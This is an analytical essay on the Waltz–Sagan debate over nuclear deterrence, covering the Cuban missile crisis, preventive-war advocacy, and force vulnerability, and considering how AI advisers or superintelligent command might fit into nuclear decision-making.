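# Rational deterrence, organizational failure and nuclear weapons under superintelligent command

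## What stable deterrence requires and where Waltz and Sagan disagree

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear reply so damaging that the attack would not be worth making. Nuclear-armed states have relied on it since the early cold war, and political scientists still disagree about why it has held and how close it has come to failing. The best-known disagreement is between two Americans, Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013) and Scott Sagan of Stanford University. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make their owners careful because any leader can see how destructive a nuclear war would be. Sagan argues that leaders' fear is not enough because military organizations look after the weapons, and organizations make mistakes, cling to routines and pursue their own interests.

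Both men drew on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) took the conduct of Kennedy and Khrushchev as an illustration of how cautious these weapons make states: "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" Sagan looked at what happened at lower levels of the American military during the crisis. He and Waltz later wrote a book together, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, and his chapter reports that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own. This broke the safety rules, and when investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep it from higher authorities. On 28 October the North American Air Defense Command received word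 that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had put in a test tape that simulated an attack, and the officers on duty found this out only when no explosion came.

Both accounts can be true of the same month. Kennedy could be as careful as Waltz supposed while a few officers in Montana could start a nuclear war, a power nobody above them had granted. Waltz and Sagan disagree about how far leaders' caution extends to the people and machines that hold the weapons.

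### The terms of the argument

Waltz used "deterrence" in its literal sense of stopping someone from doing something by frightening them, and distinguished it from defence. Defence makes an attack hard to carry out, whereas a state that relies on deterrence may be unable to stop an attack and counts on punishing the attacker afterwards. This requires a second-strike force, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate.

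A state has a second-strike force as long as no rival has a counterforce capability against it, whatever the ratio of warheads. This uses "counterforce" in its older, strict sense, which Waltz wanted to restore. A rival has a counterforce capability if, by striking first, it could destroy so many of the other side's missiles and bombers that it would reluctantly accept retaliation from the rest. The size of an arsenal is therefore a poor guide to whether a state has a second-strike force.

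Preventive and preemptive first strikes are easy to confuse. A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The rival may pose no threat yet, but the balance of power is shifting in its favor. Waltz's example, then recent, was Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981. A state attacks preemptively because it believes the other side is about to attack. Vulnerability creates this motive. If each of two states could destroy most of the other's forces in one surprise attack, each has a reason to go first, if only for fear that the other will.

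Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that a government in a stable situation may still deliberately choose war because it sees no other way to protect a core interest. Stability prevents wars that neither side wants but that begin because waiting looks too dangerous.

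Nuclear weapons might also be used without a considered decision by anyone entitled to make it. In *Nuclear Risks*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024) define accidental use as use by error, for instance through a technical malfunction and associated human fallibility. Unauthorized use is use by rogue officials or by people outside the state, including with a lost or stolen weapon. They distinguish both from doctrinal use, which follows a state's declared policy, and escalatory use, which grows out of a crisis, but warn that the categories overlap. The events of 1962 support that warning. Malmstrom was plainly a case of exposure to unauthorized use, but the Tampa alarm is harder to classify, because the proper authority could have ordered a launch in reply by the proper procedure and still have done so in error.

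### Three requirements, in two versions

Sagan sorted the dispute by asking what would have to be true for two nuclear rivals to deter each other reliably, and he named three operational requirements:

1. There must be no preventive war during the transition period, when one state has nuclear weapons and its rival is still building them.
2. Both states must have forces that could retaliate after a first strike, and not merely weapons that could do unacceptable damage if nobody struck them first.
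3. The arsenals must not be prone to accidental or unauthorized use.

Waltz and those who agree with him expect states to meet all three requirements, since every state has an obvious interest in doing so. Sagan calls this a very problematic belief because a state's armed forces can fail to act in the state's interest.

Waltz's own list, from 1981, leaves out preventive war, which he dealt with separately. His three requirements all concern the deterrent force itself. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack and launch one of its own. The force's survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be false alarms. The weapons must not be susceptible to accidental or unauthorized use.

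The word "appear" matters because, for Waltz, deterrence depends on what the adversary believes. A small power might deploy ten real warheads and ten dummies and let its enemies guess at a higher number, since its enemies need only believe that a few warheads might survive. Sagan's second requirement concerns what the forces could actually do after an attack, so a successful bluff would fail it while satisfying Waltz's wording.

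Sagan's list has no separate item for Waltz's clause about false alarms, but Waltz had good reason to include it. A state can try to protect its missiles by planning to launch them on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive. In theory the force then survives, but any faulty radar or misplaced test tape could cause a war. Sagan's three requirements can still serve as a common basis for comparing the two, provided that the third also covers launches on false warning.

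The requirements also conflict with each other. A state that lets officers in the field launch without waiting for the capital can retaliate even if an attack kills its leaders. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats. But each delegation increases the number of people who could launch when they should not. Separating warheads from missiles, which Sagan recommends to the large nuclear powers, makes accidents less likely but slows retaliation. Baklitskiy and Opatowski observe that some risk is intrinsic to nuclear weapons and critical to deterrence, since a threat that could never lead to a launch would deter nobody. "Stable" therefore has to mean something like a level of risk high enough to deter the enemy but low enough not to cause the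 war itself. Much of the disagreement between Waltz and Sagan is about how wide that margin is in practice.

### From "more" to "why"

The exchange began as an argument about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. In 1981, in Adelphi Paper 171 of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Waltz counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and imagined a future world with ten, twelve or eighteen. Sagan came to the subject from nuclear operations. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) records that he spent 1984–85 in the nuclear and chemical division of the organization that serves the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) covered accidents and nuclear weapons, and his article "The Perils of Proliferation" (1994), in the journal *International Security*, set a theory of organizations against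 Waltz's theory of deterrence.

The joint book followed in 1995. A second edition in 2002 added India and Pakistan, terrorism and missile defence, and a third in 2012 added Iraq, Iran, North Korea and the proposal to abolish nuclear weapons. Waltz and Sagan kept writing together, sometimes as opponents and sometimes as co-authors, until Waltz died in 2013.

The publisher's description of Waltz and Sagan's first edition reduces the dispute to two slogans, "more may be better" and "more will be worse". Framed this way, the dispute is about whether more states should have nuclear weapons, a policy question that depends on much besides deterrence, such as which states would get them and how stable their governments are. One of Sagan's two central arguments rests on such a factor, since he expects future nuclear states to lack the civilian control that kept American officers in check.

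Sagan also argues that professional militaries share biases, routines and parochial interests (aims of a subunit or a leader that differ from those of the whole organization or state), and that these are likely to cause deterrence failures wherever strong outside control is missing. This claim doesn't depend on how many nuclear states there are. He took much of his evidence from the United States because he regarded it as a tough test. Its military is highly professional and answers to strong civilian authority, so problems found there should be worse elsewhere. Waltz's mechanism is just as general, since he meant it to hold for small nuclear powers as well as big ones.

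Waltz and Sagan's dispute over proliferation rests on the question of what makes possessing nuclear weapons safe or dangerous. That question can be considered separately, because a reader could accept Waltz's answer and still oppose a particular country acquiring the bomb.

The two questions also need different evidence. The blog Arms Control Wonk, in *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), called the debate a completely unfair fight, since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is a fair point about forecasts, although Waltz had conceded in 1981 that nobody can say nuclear weapons will never be used. It is less helpful for judging whether fear of retaliation prevents war. A single accidental launch would show that the third requirement can fail, but not whether fear of retaliation had prevented other wars. Nor do decades without nuclear war by themselves show that fear was the reason.

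### Three places for AI in nuclear command

Waltz and Sagan both assumed that humans would be the ones fearing retaliation and running the organizations that control nuclear weapons. A sufficiently capable AI might take over some or all of this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". That is a much higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. How either would affect deterrence depends heavily on the job a state gives it, and there are three arrangements to distinguish.

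In the first, AI advises and people decide. The AI reads sensor data, estimates an adversary's intentions or recommends a response. Tests of AI-based nuclear advisors date back decades, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). The paper proposes separate rules for launch decisions and advice. It calls for a ban on AI launch decisions, even under human oversight, and for either a ban or tight limits on AI that advises on nuclear strategy.

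In the second arrangement, people delegate tasks. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes the general military form, in which a commander keeps ultimate authority over the mission and its outcome, sets the intent and limits, and leaves parts of the execution to AI-enabled systems. The paper uses a small-scale scenario in which an uncrewed ground vehicle rescues a wounded soldier. A nuclear equivalent might be an AI that moves mobile launchers to keep them hidden, under orders that limit where they may go and give it no power to fire.

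The line between these two is less firm than it looks. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) separates command, which sets the intent and the initial conditions, from control, which adjusts them as events unfold. It points out that when an AI agent looks for information on its own, its choice of sources determines what the commander has to reason with, so the agent gains decision rights, often without anyone in the organization having decided to grant them. If an AI adviser had been on duty during the Tampa alarm and had chosen which other radars to check, and in what order, it would have settled much of the matter before any officer gave an opinion.

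The third arrangement is superintelligent command, in which an AI far better than people at nearly every task interprets the warnings, decides and directs the nuclear forces. This goes further than the automation of nuclear use, which Schwartz and Horowitz describe as a computer system that, once someone has turned it on, could launch without further human intervention. A crude machine following fixed rules could fit that description, and the Soviet "Dead Hand", also known as Perimeter, came close. It monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, then checked whether the link to the leadership still worked. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Horowitz notes that accounts differ on how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed, but on this description a person still took the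 last step. Under superintelligent command, the AI would take that step as well, and it would use judgement instead of following a checklist as Dead Hand did.

No state is known to have put its nuclear weapons under superintelligent command, and France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have all said that they will not bring AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues still think that a race for advanced AI could push states towards delegating launch decisions, and that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. They grant that delegation could make decisions more rational. They also worry that a machine might miss things people grasp intuitively, but this worry applies to AI that falls short of superintelligence, so it leaves open whether a superintelligence would miss them too.

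Waltz died too early to join this discussion, and none of the books and journal articles that Sagan lists has artificial intelligence in its title. Any account of what their theories imply for a superintelligent command is therefore an inference from what they wrote about people.

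## The rational-deterrence view: fear of retaliation makes states careful

Waltz argues that states look after their own security because no world government protects them, and that war becomes less likely as its expected harm grows relative to the possible gains. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* applies this argument to nuclear weapons, which make the potential harm enormous. A state that attacks a nuclear power's vital interests risks retaliation that could destroy what its rulers most want to keep, including the country they rule. Waltz holds that rulers can see this without much information or skill, so they hold back. They become more cautious as the stakes rise, because the closer an attacker comes to winning, the more reason it has to expect a nuclear reply.

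### Why the danger is easy to see

Waltz blamed most wars on miscalculation. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War with little information because they expected to beat Russia easily. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped to win, although both thought their forces were about equal. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 even though it could succeed only if a series of unlikely events occurred. Sane leaders can take such gambles because the course of a conventional war is hard to forecast, and defeat, if it comes at all, is distant and usually bearable.

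The outcome that matters most to a ruler is easier to forecast in a nuclear war, because each warhead that gets through can ruin a city. Suppose an intelligence service reports that two enemy warheads would survive an attack, when the true number is ten. A ruler who believes the report still faces the loss of two cities. To show how much that could mean, Waltz asked what would be left of Israel without Tel Aviv and Haifa. He thought that Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for much of the 1960s, had asked the wrong question when he tried to set how much of the Soviet Union the United States had to be able to destroy. McNamara's answers ranged from a fifth to a quarter of the population and from half to two-thirds of industry.

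He held that uncertainty helps to cause conventional wars but prevents nuclear ones. Leaders considering a conventional war are unsure whether they will win, which leaves room for hope, while leaders considering a nuclear war are unsure whether they will survive.

Waltz used the same argument to answer an old worry about credibility. Once an enemy has struck, retaliation gains the victim nothing and may bring down more warheads, so a rational victim might do nothing, and a ruthless attacker might count on that. Drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, Waltz replied that no state can bet heavily on another state's rationality. To be deterred, an attacker only has to believe that the victim *may* retaliate. This reply depends on governments being unable to predict each other very well. An attacker who could predict with near certainty that its victim would not retaliate would have much less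 to fear.

### How much rationality the argument needs

Waltz assumed much less about leaders than the label "rational deterrence" suggests. Following Shai Feldman, who had written about Arab leaders, he argued that rulers avoid inordinate risks because they are "sensitive to costs", not because they make intricate calculations. His test cases were Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, whom people often cited at the time as too irrational to have the bomb. Amin slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but he stopped goading Britain once it looked as if British troops might come. Qaddafi let other Arab leaders mediate after Libya and Egypt raided each other in July 1977. Neither case involved a nuclear threat, so they are evidence only that such men mind losing power, which is all Waltz needed them to show.

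Waltz said much the same about Iran three decades later. In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* (2012), he wrote that Iranian policy was made by "perfectly sane ayatollahs" who wanted to survive like any other leaders. They had warned that they might close the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, but they left it open when the European Union announced an oil embargo.

Hitler is a harder case. Waltz thought that the prospect of massive death in Germany would almost surely have restrained him in the 1930s, when his calculations were still realistic. He granted that it is easy to imagine the Hitler of 1945 firing nuclear warheads at his enemies whatever happened to Germany. But he argued that no country would press a nuclear power to the point of decisive defeat. He also argued that a doomed ruler loses authority, and that "one man alone does not make war." Early in 1945, Hitler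 apparently ordered gas warfare, and no one responded.

In this second answer, the safeguard is that the generals still care about costs when the ruler no longer does, and so refuse his orders. Elsewhere Waltz relied on subordinates to carry out a cautious ruler's wishes, so his argument needs officers who obey sensible orders and refuse suicidal ones. Human officers may well be like that, but this is a stronger assumption than that the ruler cares about costs.

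### How small a risk is enough

Waltz did no formal calculation, and he approvingly quoted Patrick Morgan's remark that anyone who tries to compute the losses from a nuclear war has missed the point. But simple arithmetic shows how much room for error Waltz's argument leaves.

Let *G* be what an attacker gains if the victim does not retaliate, *L* what the attacker loses if the victim does, and *r* the probability of retaliation. On average the attack is worth

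(1 − *r*)*G* − *rL*,

which is negative whenever *r* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the possible loss is about as large as the possible gain, attacking is worthwhile whenever success is more likely than not. This is how Waltz describes the conventional world, where a country can sensibly attack if it thinks success is probable. In a nuclear world, he wrote, success must be "assured". If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of retaliation is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent, so the attacker has to be about 99.9 percent sure of escaping it.

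The calculation also supports his claim that large errors do not matter. A leader who underestimates the loss tenfold would put the threshold at about 1 percent, and one who overestimates it tenfold would put it at about 0.01 percent. If the real chance of retaliation is one in ten, the attack is a bad bet on any of these estimates, and it remains a bad bet as long as the loss is more than nine times the gain. In 1962 the American Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba with an air strike but would not guarantee the rest. That would have been an excellent result for a bombing raid, but far short of what a disarming strike requires.

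The formula treats waiting as harmless, but a leader who believes that the enemy is about to strike expects waiting to bring losses. If the expected loss from waiting is *W*, the threshold becomes (*G* + *W*)/(*G* + *L*). With a *W* of 500 and the other numbers unchanged, it rises from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent, and an attack that was absurd begins to look arguable. Analysts were studying the choice between striking and waiting by 1960, when Daniel Ellsberg wrote *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* at the RAND Corporation. Another strategist, Albert Wohlstetter, imagined Soviet leaders who strike first to save a failing regime because holding back looks even worse.

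Waltz found such scenarios bizarre. He objected that their inventors never explained how striking a state that could still retaliate would save anybody, or why other governments would let a nuclear power become so desperate. In the formula's terms, he expected second-strike forces to keep *r* and *L* high and rivals' caution to keep *W* low. But *W* depends on what a leader believes, so a faulty radar could raise it even when rivals are cautious.

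### Preventive strikes, survival and control

Waltz thought preventive strikes were possible but rarely ended a rival's nuclear program. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's early program. An attack is fairly safe while the rival plainly cannot build a weapon, but the rival can start again, so the attacker must keep striking or occupy the country. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq, he argued, won Iraq support from other Arab states and made Arabs more determined to get the bomb. An attack later in a program is riskier because outsiders cannot be sure that the rival has no warhead. Even the lack of a test would not settle the matter, since the bomb dropped on Hiroshima was of an untested type.

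North Korea fitted this pattern, as Waltz argued in *Waltz Responds* (2010), a reply to Sagan. George W. Bush had called a North Korean bomb unacceptable, but Washington then accepted it because attacking the country's nuclear facilities would have been worse. By this reasoning, preventive war is a poor choice in most cases, though not always irrational.

Waltz thought a nuclear arsenal would be hard to destroy in a first strike because the attacker would have to know how many warheads the victim had and where each one was, and be sure that none would move or fire before the attack landed. Warheads are also small and light, which makes them easier to hide. If terrorists could hide a stolen bomb, as many people feared, he saw no reason why a government could not hide its own.

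In 1979 an analyst writing as Justin Galen estimated that China had 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful reliability and 80 obsolete bombers, and thought that the Soviet Union had located virtually all of them. Galen doubted that such a force could deter Moscow. Waltz thought it could, because Soviet leaders would fear losing Vladivostok and Novosibirsk to the weapons they had not located.

A force that can survive an attack does not need to fire at the first alarm, so hiding the weapons should also reduce the danger from false warnings. Waltz was less consistent here than elsewhere. He argued that the Soviet Union could not safely attack American land-based missiles, in part because it would have to worry that the United States might launch them on warning. "Uncertainty deters," he added. This argument is hard to reconcile with his requirement that a force should not have to fire early to survive.

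Waltz's answer on accidents and unauthorized use was mostly about incentives. A state that builds nuclear weapons must have skilled scientists and engineers, and it has every reason to make them take good care of the weapons, because a stray warhead could bring retaliation. In 2012 he extended the argument to terrorism, saying that a government that has spent heavily and run great risks to build a bomb will not hand it to a group it can neither trust nor manage. He added that the American, Soviet and Chinese arsenals had stayed under control in their early years, when the weapons were crude and relations were most hostile. This argument about control is the weakest part of his case, because it goes almost directly from what states want to what they will get, and most of Sagan's evidence concerns how the two differ.

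In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz wrote that one may prefer civilian control but that preventing a highly destructive war does not depend on it. Serving officers had sat in the Soviet Politburo, and in China the civil and military branches of government were fused. Waltz cared whether the people in charge would keep destruction within bounds, and he thought soldiers might be more cautious than civilians because generals dislike fighting under unfamiliar conditions and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like.

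### What the record can support

Waltz grew more confident over the years. In 1981 he called his hopes for a world with more nuclear powers a tentative conclusion. By 1988 he wrote in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero". In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), he attacked the belief that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon. He had argued earlier that a few carefully aimed warheads would sober everyone involved and lead to rapid de-escalation. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* (2010), he claimed that the weapons' effect overwhelms the character of the states that own them, so every new nuclear power had behaved just like the old ones.

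The same article makes the boldest version of his historical claim, that states with nuclear weapons have never fought one another. This is true only of full-scale war. In an interview two years later, Waltz himself cited the Soviet–Chinese border fighting of 1969 as the kind of deadly skirmish that remains possible between nuclear states (Keck, 2012, *Kenneth Waltz on “Why Iran Should Get the Bomb”*).

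It is harder to say how much of that peace is due to nuclear weapons. In the 1980s Waltz himself gave two causes, the weapons and the division of the world between two great powers, which made clear to each where the danger lay. The peace among nuclear states continued after the Soviet collapse ended that division, which counts in favor of the weapons as a cause.

Some critics accept that nuclear weapons discourage all-out attacks but deny that they make states cautious in general. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest's review of the second edition of Waltz and Sagan's joint book, pointed out that each side in a dispute can exploit the other's fear. A government convinced that its opponent will always back down has every reason to make threats, and two governments each convinced of this about the other are in serious trouble. The review noted that Soviet policy hardened after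 Moscow broke the American nuclear monopoly in 1949. It also challenged Waltz's reading of the Cuban crisis, since Kennedy's government accepted a showdown that Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought could well lead to general war.

Waltz answered that a defender ordinarily values its own territory more than an attacker values taking it, and that both sides know this. The argument works well for a homeland but is weaker for Berlin or Cuba, and Waltz accepted that deterrence does not cover territory where claims are unclear and disputed. The American political scientist Colin Kahl made a similar point about Iran. He conceded that deterrence would probably stop Iran from deliberately using a bomb, but in a reply excerpted by the Rising Powers Initiative he cited research suggesting that new nuclear states often become more reckless at lower levels of conflict. In their exchange, *Iran and the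 Bomb* (Kahl and Waltz, 2012), Waltz was willing to accept more low-level conflict if it came with stability between nuclear powers.

### The premises

With the policy advice taken out, Waltz's argument needs three things to be true:

1. Whoever decides on nuclear use values something that a rival can destroy, and minds losing it far more than it wants anything an attack could win.
2. Enough of the rival's force might survive a first strike for retaliation to remain a real possibility.
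3. The decision-maker has enough control over the people and machines below it for its interest in caution to govern what the weapons actually do.

To retaliate, the rival must also know who attacked. Waltz again thought a small chance of this was enough to deter, since a government that sets off a bomb anonymously cannot be sure of staying anonymous.

None of the listed premises requires the decision-maker to be human, but Waltz believed them largely because of facts about people: rulers want to still have a country to rule, military advisers cannot promise a perfect strike, and generals are patriotic and dislike the unknown. Anyone applying the argument to a different kind of decision-maker would need other grounds for believing the premises.

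### The arsenals nobody needed

The rational-deterrence argument does not easily explain why both superpowers kept building nuclear weapons during the cold war if far fewer were enough to deter an attack. Waltz reported that in 1978 the United States had about 9,850 strategic warheads on land, at sea and in bombers. One study estimated that the best surprise attack the Soviet Union could make in the mid-1980s would leave about 6,400 of them. A thousand warheads from submarines could destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industrial targets.

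In 1981 Waltz explained the superpowers' nuclear buildup by saying that each had mixed deterrence with plans for fighting a nuclear war, and that a state with such plans has to compare its forces with the enemy's. This doesn't explain why they kept such plans when, by his reasoning, neither could win. In 1988 he called the buildup a puzzle whose solution lay entirely inside the two countries. He never came to think it sensible, and Tobia (2012), in *The Upside of a Nuclear-Armed Iran*, quoted him as saying that the superpowers had piled up weapons "beyond all possible use and reason".

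Waltz could accept the puzzle because he thought a theory of international politics should describe the pressures on states without trying to explain each state's policy, much as a theory of markets can do without a theory of the firm. Surplus warheads wasted money, but they did not weaken deterrence as long as neither side could disarm the other. This is a fair defense of his claim that fear of retaliation prevents war. But it also means accepting that for decades something inside both governments outweighed the logic of deterrence when they decided what to build. The third premise requires that nothing outweigh that logic when they decide how to guard the weapons, when to put them on alert and who can fire them.

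## The organizational view: militaries may not deliver what deterrence needs

Waltz blamed "decades of fuzzy thinking" for leaving a government with thousands of warheads it did not need. In *More Will Be Worse*, his chapter of their joint book, Sagan saw no reason why such thinking should always err on the side of more. It could presumably also leave a government with too few warheads that would survive an attack.

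Sagan writes that political scientists assume states act rationally because this makes prediction easier, and that no test has established that they do. He assumes instead that leaders try to act rationally but depend on organizations for information, for options and for carrying out their decisions.

### Limited reason and divided interests

The theory has two roots. One is bounded rationality, an idea from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. People and organizations try to act sensibly, but they have limited information, attention and computing capacity, so they rely on routines and shortcuts. A large organization can coordinate thousands of people only if most of them follow rules written in advance, and those rules often determine what it does on a given day. Staff tend to take the first option that is good enough. They look for trouble where their training and last job taught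 them to look. They may pursue a measure or a rule in place of the purpose behind it, which organization theorists call goal displacement. They also sort what they see into the organization's categories and, as Simon and James March observed, come to treat those categories as facts about the world.

The other root is conflict inside the organization. Charles Perrow, a sociologist whose theory of accidents Sagan also uses, argued that such conflict comes from the way organizations divide work and would arise whoever held the jobs. In firms, sales departments quarrel with production departments, and in prisons, the staff who treat inmates quarrel with the staff who guard them. In the armed forces, weapon crews want different things from their commanders, and each service wants different things from the Joint Chiefs. An air force that protects its budget and independence may be acting rationally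 in its own interest but may leave the country worse defended.

None of this requires a mad or stupid leader. In an abstract on Stanford University's *Arms Control* page, Sagan writes that pessimists about India and Pakistan base their case on the fact that military organizations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons, not on irrational statesmen. Waltz's remarks about Amin, Qaddafi and the ayatollahs therefore address a different argument. Sagan ends *The Limits of Safety*, in lines reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, by saying that the American military did better during the cold war than anyone should reasonably have expected, and that the problems he found "were not the product of incompetent organizations."

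### Why officers might favor preventive war

Waltz thought that preventive strikes rarely make sense and that nobody would risk one against a rival that might have even a few warheads. He also denied that soldiers are keener than civilians to use force in a crisis. Sagan partly agrees. After China entered the Korean War in late 1950, Truman's senior military and civilian advisers both recommended against using the atomic bomb in Korea. But Sagan thinks preventive war is a special case, because officers' beliefs, training and jobs all incline them toward it.

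Military officers are more likely than civilians to think that war with a hostile rival is inevitable in the long run, both because of who chooses a military career and because officers spend years among others who chose it. Anyone who believes this has a reason to fight while their side is ahead. Officers also learn to define victory as the defeat of the enemy's forces, so they give less weight to outrage among allies or voters. They prefer to attack because an attacker can use its prepared plans under conditions it has chosen, while a defender has to react. They plan one step at a time and see running a ruined enemy country as the politicians' job, so they focus on the war rather than the peace after it.

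The belief that war is coming anyway raises *W*, the expected loss from waiting, and if *W* is high enough, even a very risky first strike looks better than waiting. An officer can therefore be as sensitive to losses as Waltz would want and still recommend attacking.

Sagan found many examples of such advice in the American archives. In a top-secret report of September 1945, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for readiness to strike first when an aggressor's forces were gathering. In April 1950, NSC-68, a policy paper for Truman, objected to preventive war because atomic bombing would probably not make the Kremlin surrender or keep it from dominating most of Eurasia, and because both Americans and their allies would find the attack repugnant. Truman later told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, and in September he dismissed the commandant of the Air War College, Major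 General Orvil Anderson, for advocating it to the press. Some civilians also wanted preventive war, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, but inside the government military officers were its most persistent advocates.

Military leaders made the case for preventive war again under Eisenhower. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the head of the Air Force, sent the Joint Chiefs a memorandum called "The Coming National Crisis". He expected the Soviet Union to build enough nuclear weapons that American forces could no longer ensure the country's survival. He argued that if the United States had not achieved its aims by then, it had to be ready to support decisions that might involve general war, or its survival would depend on "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". In mid-1954 the Joint Chiefs' Advanced Study Group briefed Eisenhower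 on a report that, according to a contemporary memorandum, pointed unmistakably towards deliberately starting a war before Soviet thermonuclear forces could seriously threaten the American mainland.

In Sagan's reading, Eisenhower had no moral objection to preventive war. He doubted that war was inevitable and hoped that the Soviet system would collapse from within. He also considered the aftermath, which the military's studies tended to leave out. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" He then described a starving region without government, stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

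The Joint Chiefs' collective advice was milder than Twining's. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1954) for 24 November, their chairman, Admiral Arthur Radford, said that they could guarantee success in a war only if it came before the Soviet Union had plentiful atomic weapons. He predicted a showdown by 1959 or 1960 if the United States kept merely reacting to Communist moves. Sagan rightly quotes both remarks as examples of "better now than later" thinking. But when pressed for specific actions, Radford said the Chiefs could not suggest any, since the right ones would not be purely military. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles took them to want greater risks for bigger goals, perhaps an ultimatum about Czechoslovakia. Eisenhower lost patience and asked where and how American policy was supposed to become more dynamic.

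In the National Security Council (1954) record for 21 December, Dulles says that "of course we have ruled out preventive war". He also argues against trying to break up the Soviet bloc by force, because that would probably bring on general war, would cost the United States its allies and, even if it worked, would leave Soviet nuclear weapons untouched. Twining, standing in for Radford, says he has nothing in particular to add to the Chiefs' written comments.

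Sagan claims that many senior American officers continued to favor preventive war after the Soviet Union had the bomb, which should not happen if even a rudimentary arsenal deters everyone who thinks about it. He does not claim that the United States almost attacked, or that civilians could never rationally choose preventive war.

He found similar disagreements elsewhere. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs considered a conventional strike on China's nuclear sites feasible but recommended also considering nuclear weapons, while senior State Department officials expected a nuclear China to stay weak and cautious. In 1969 the Soviet air force practiced bombing mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, but the Politburo did not approve an attack. In both cases, the politicians held back partly because of how the other superpower might react. This is the mechanism Waltz describes, but it operated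 only at the top of the government.

Pakistan is the case in which nobody outside the military could veto an attack. In 1962, its generals failed to persuade Ayub Khan, who headed a military-controlled government, to attack India while India was fighting China. He did attack three years later, hoping to take Kashmir before an expected Indian build-up. The war suggests how soldiers in power may reason, but because neither country had nuclear weapons, it does not show whether an Indian bomb would have stopped them.

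### Why forces may stay vulnerable

Waltz was most confident about the second requirement, since warheads are easy to hide and move. Sagan replies that the people who would have to hide and move them often have other priorities. Concrete shelters take money from the bombers and missiles that a service values more. Safer ways of basing weapons may need new units with new missions, which existing units resist. Officers who expect to strike first, or to launch on warning, see little point in preparing to survive an attack. Even a well-protected force may give itself away through predictable routines. Organizations mostly review their methods after a failure, which here could be a nuclear attack.

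His first example is the American Strategic Air Command (SAC), which in the mid-1950s planned to send its bombers to overseas bases close to the Soviet Union in a crisis. The routine dated from the Second World War, when the Air Force's long-range bombers had not faced air attack on their bases. To save on pipes, roads and utilities, Air Force regulations also required each base to pack its facilities closely together, which made the bases better targets. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, pointed out the danger. SAC officers resisted because they feared interference in their operations and embarrassment before Congress. The plans changed only after the analysts went around SAC and briefed senior Air Force leaders. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* disputed the wider belief that two nuclear powers automatically deter each other, and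 argued that the requirements for deterrence are stringent.

Submarines carrying ballistic missiles became the least vulnerable American nuclear weapons, but the Navy's leaders had not wanted them. Budgets were shrinking, and they feared missiles would take money from traditional ships. If the country needed missiles at sea, they said, SAC should pay for them. Submariners did not want the missiles either, because they thought a submarine's job was to sink ships with torpedoes. Supporters of the program, called Polaris, had to get an endorsement from a committee of civilian outsiders. The same committee helped rescue the land-based intercontinental missile. As late as 1956, General Curtis LeMay ranked that missile sixth among the Air Force's weapons, behind four aircraft and a cruise missile.

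Soviet forces suffered more from routine. The government tried hard to keep its missiles in Cuba secret, but the construction crews laid out the sites as they did at home, and American photo analysts recognized the patterns. The analysts found missile silos inside the Soviet Union similarly, by looking for the triple security fences that protected the warheads from theft and the wide road curves that long missile transporters needed.

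The Soviet navy left many messages to its missile submarine base at Petropavlovsk unencrypted because they travelled through an underwater cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, which it considered safe from spies. It also put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there because of the cable. In the early 1970s the crew of the American submarine *Halibut* found and tapped the cable. The US Navy learned when and where Soviet missile submarines would patrol in the Pacific, and could keep an attack submarine behind each of them. The Soviet General Staff kept trusting the cable until an American spy revealed the operation to Moscow.

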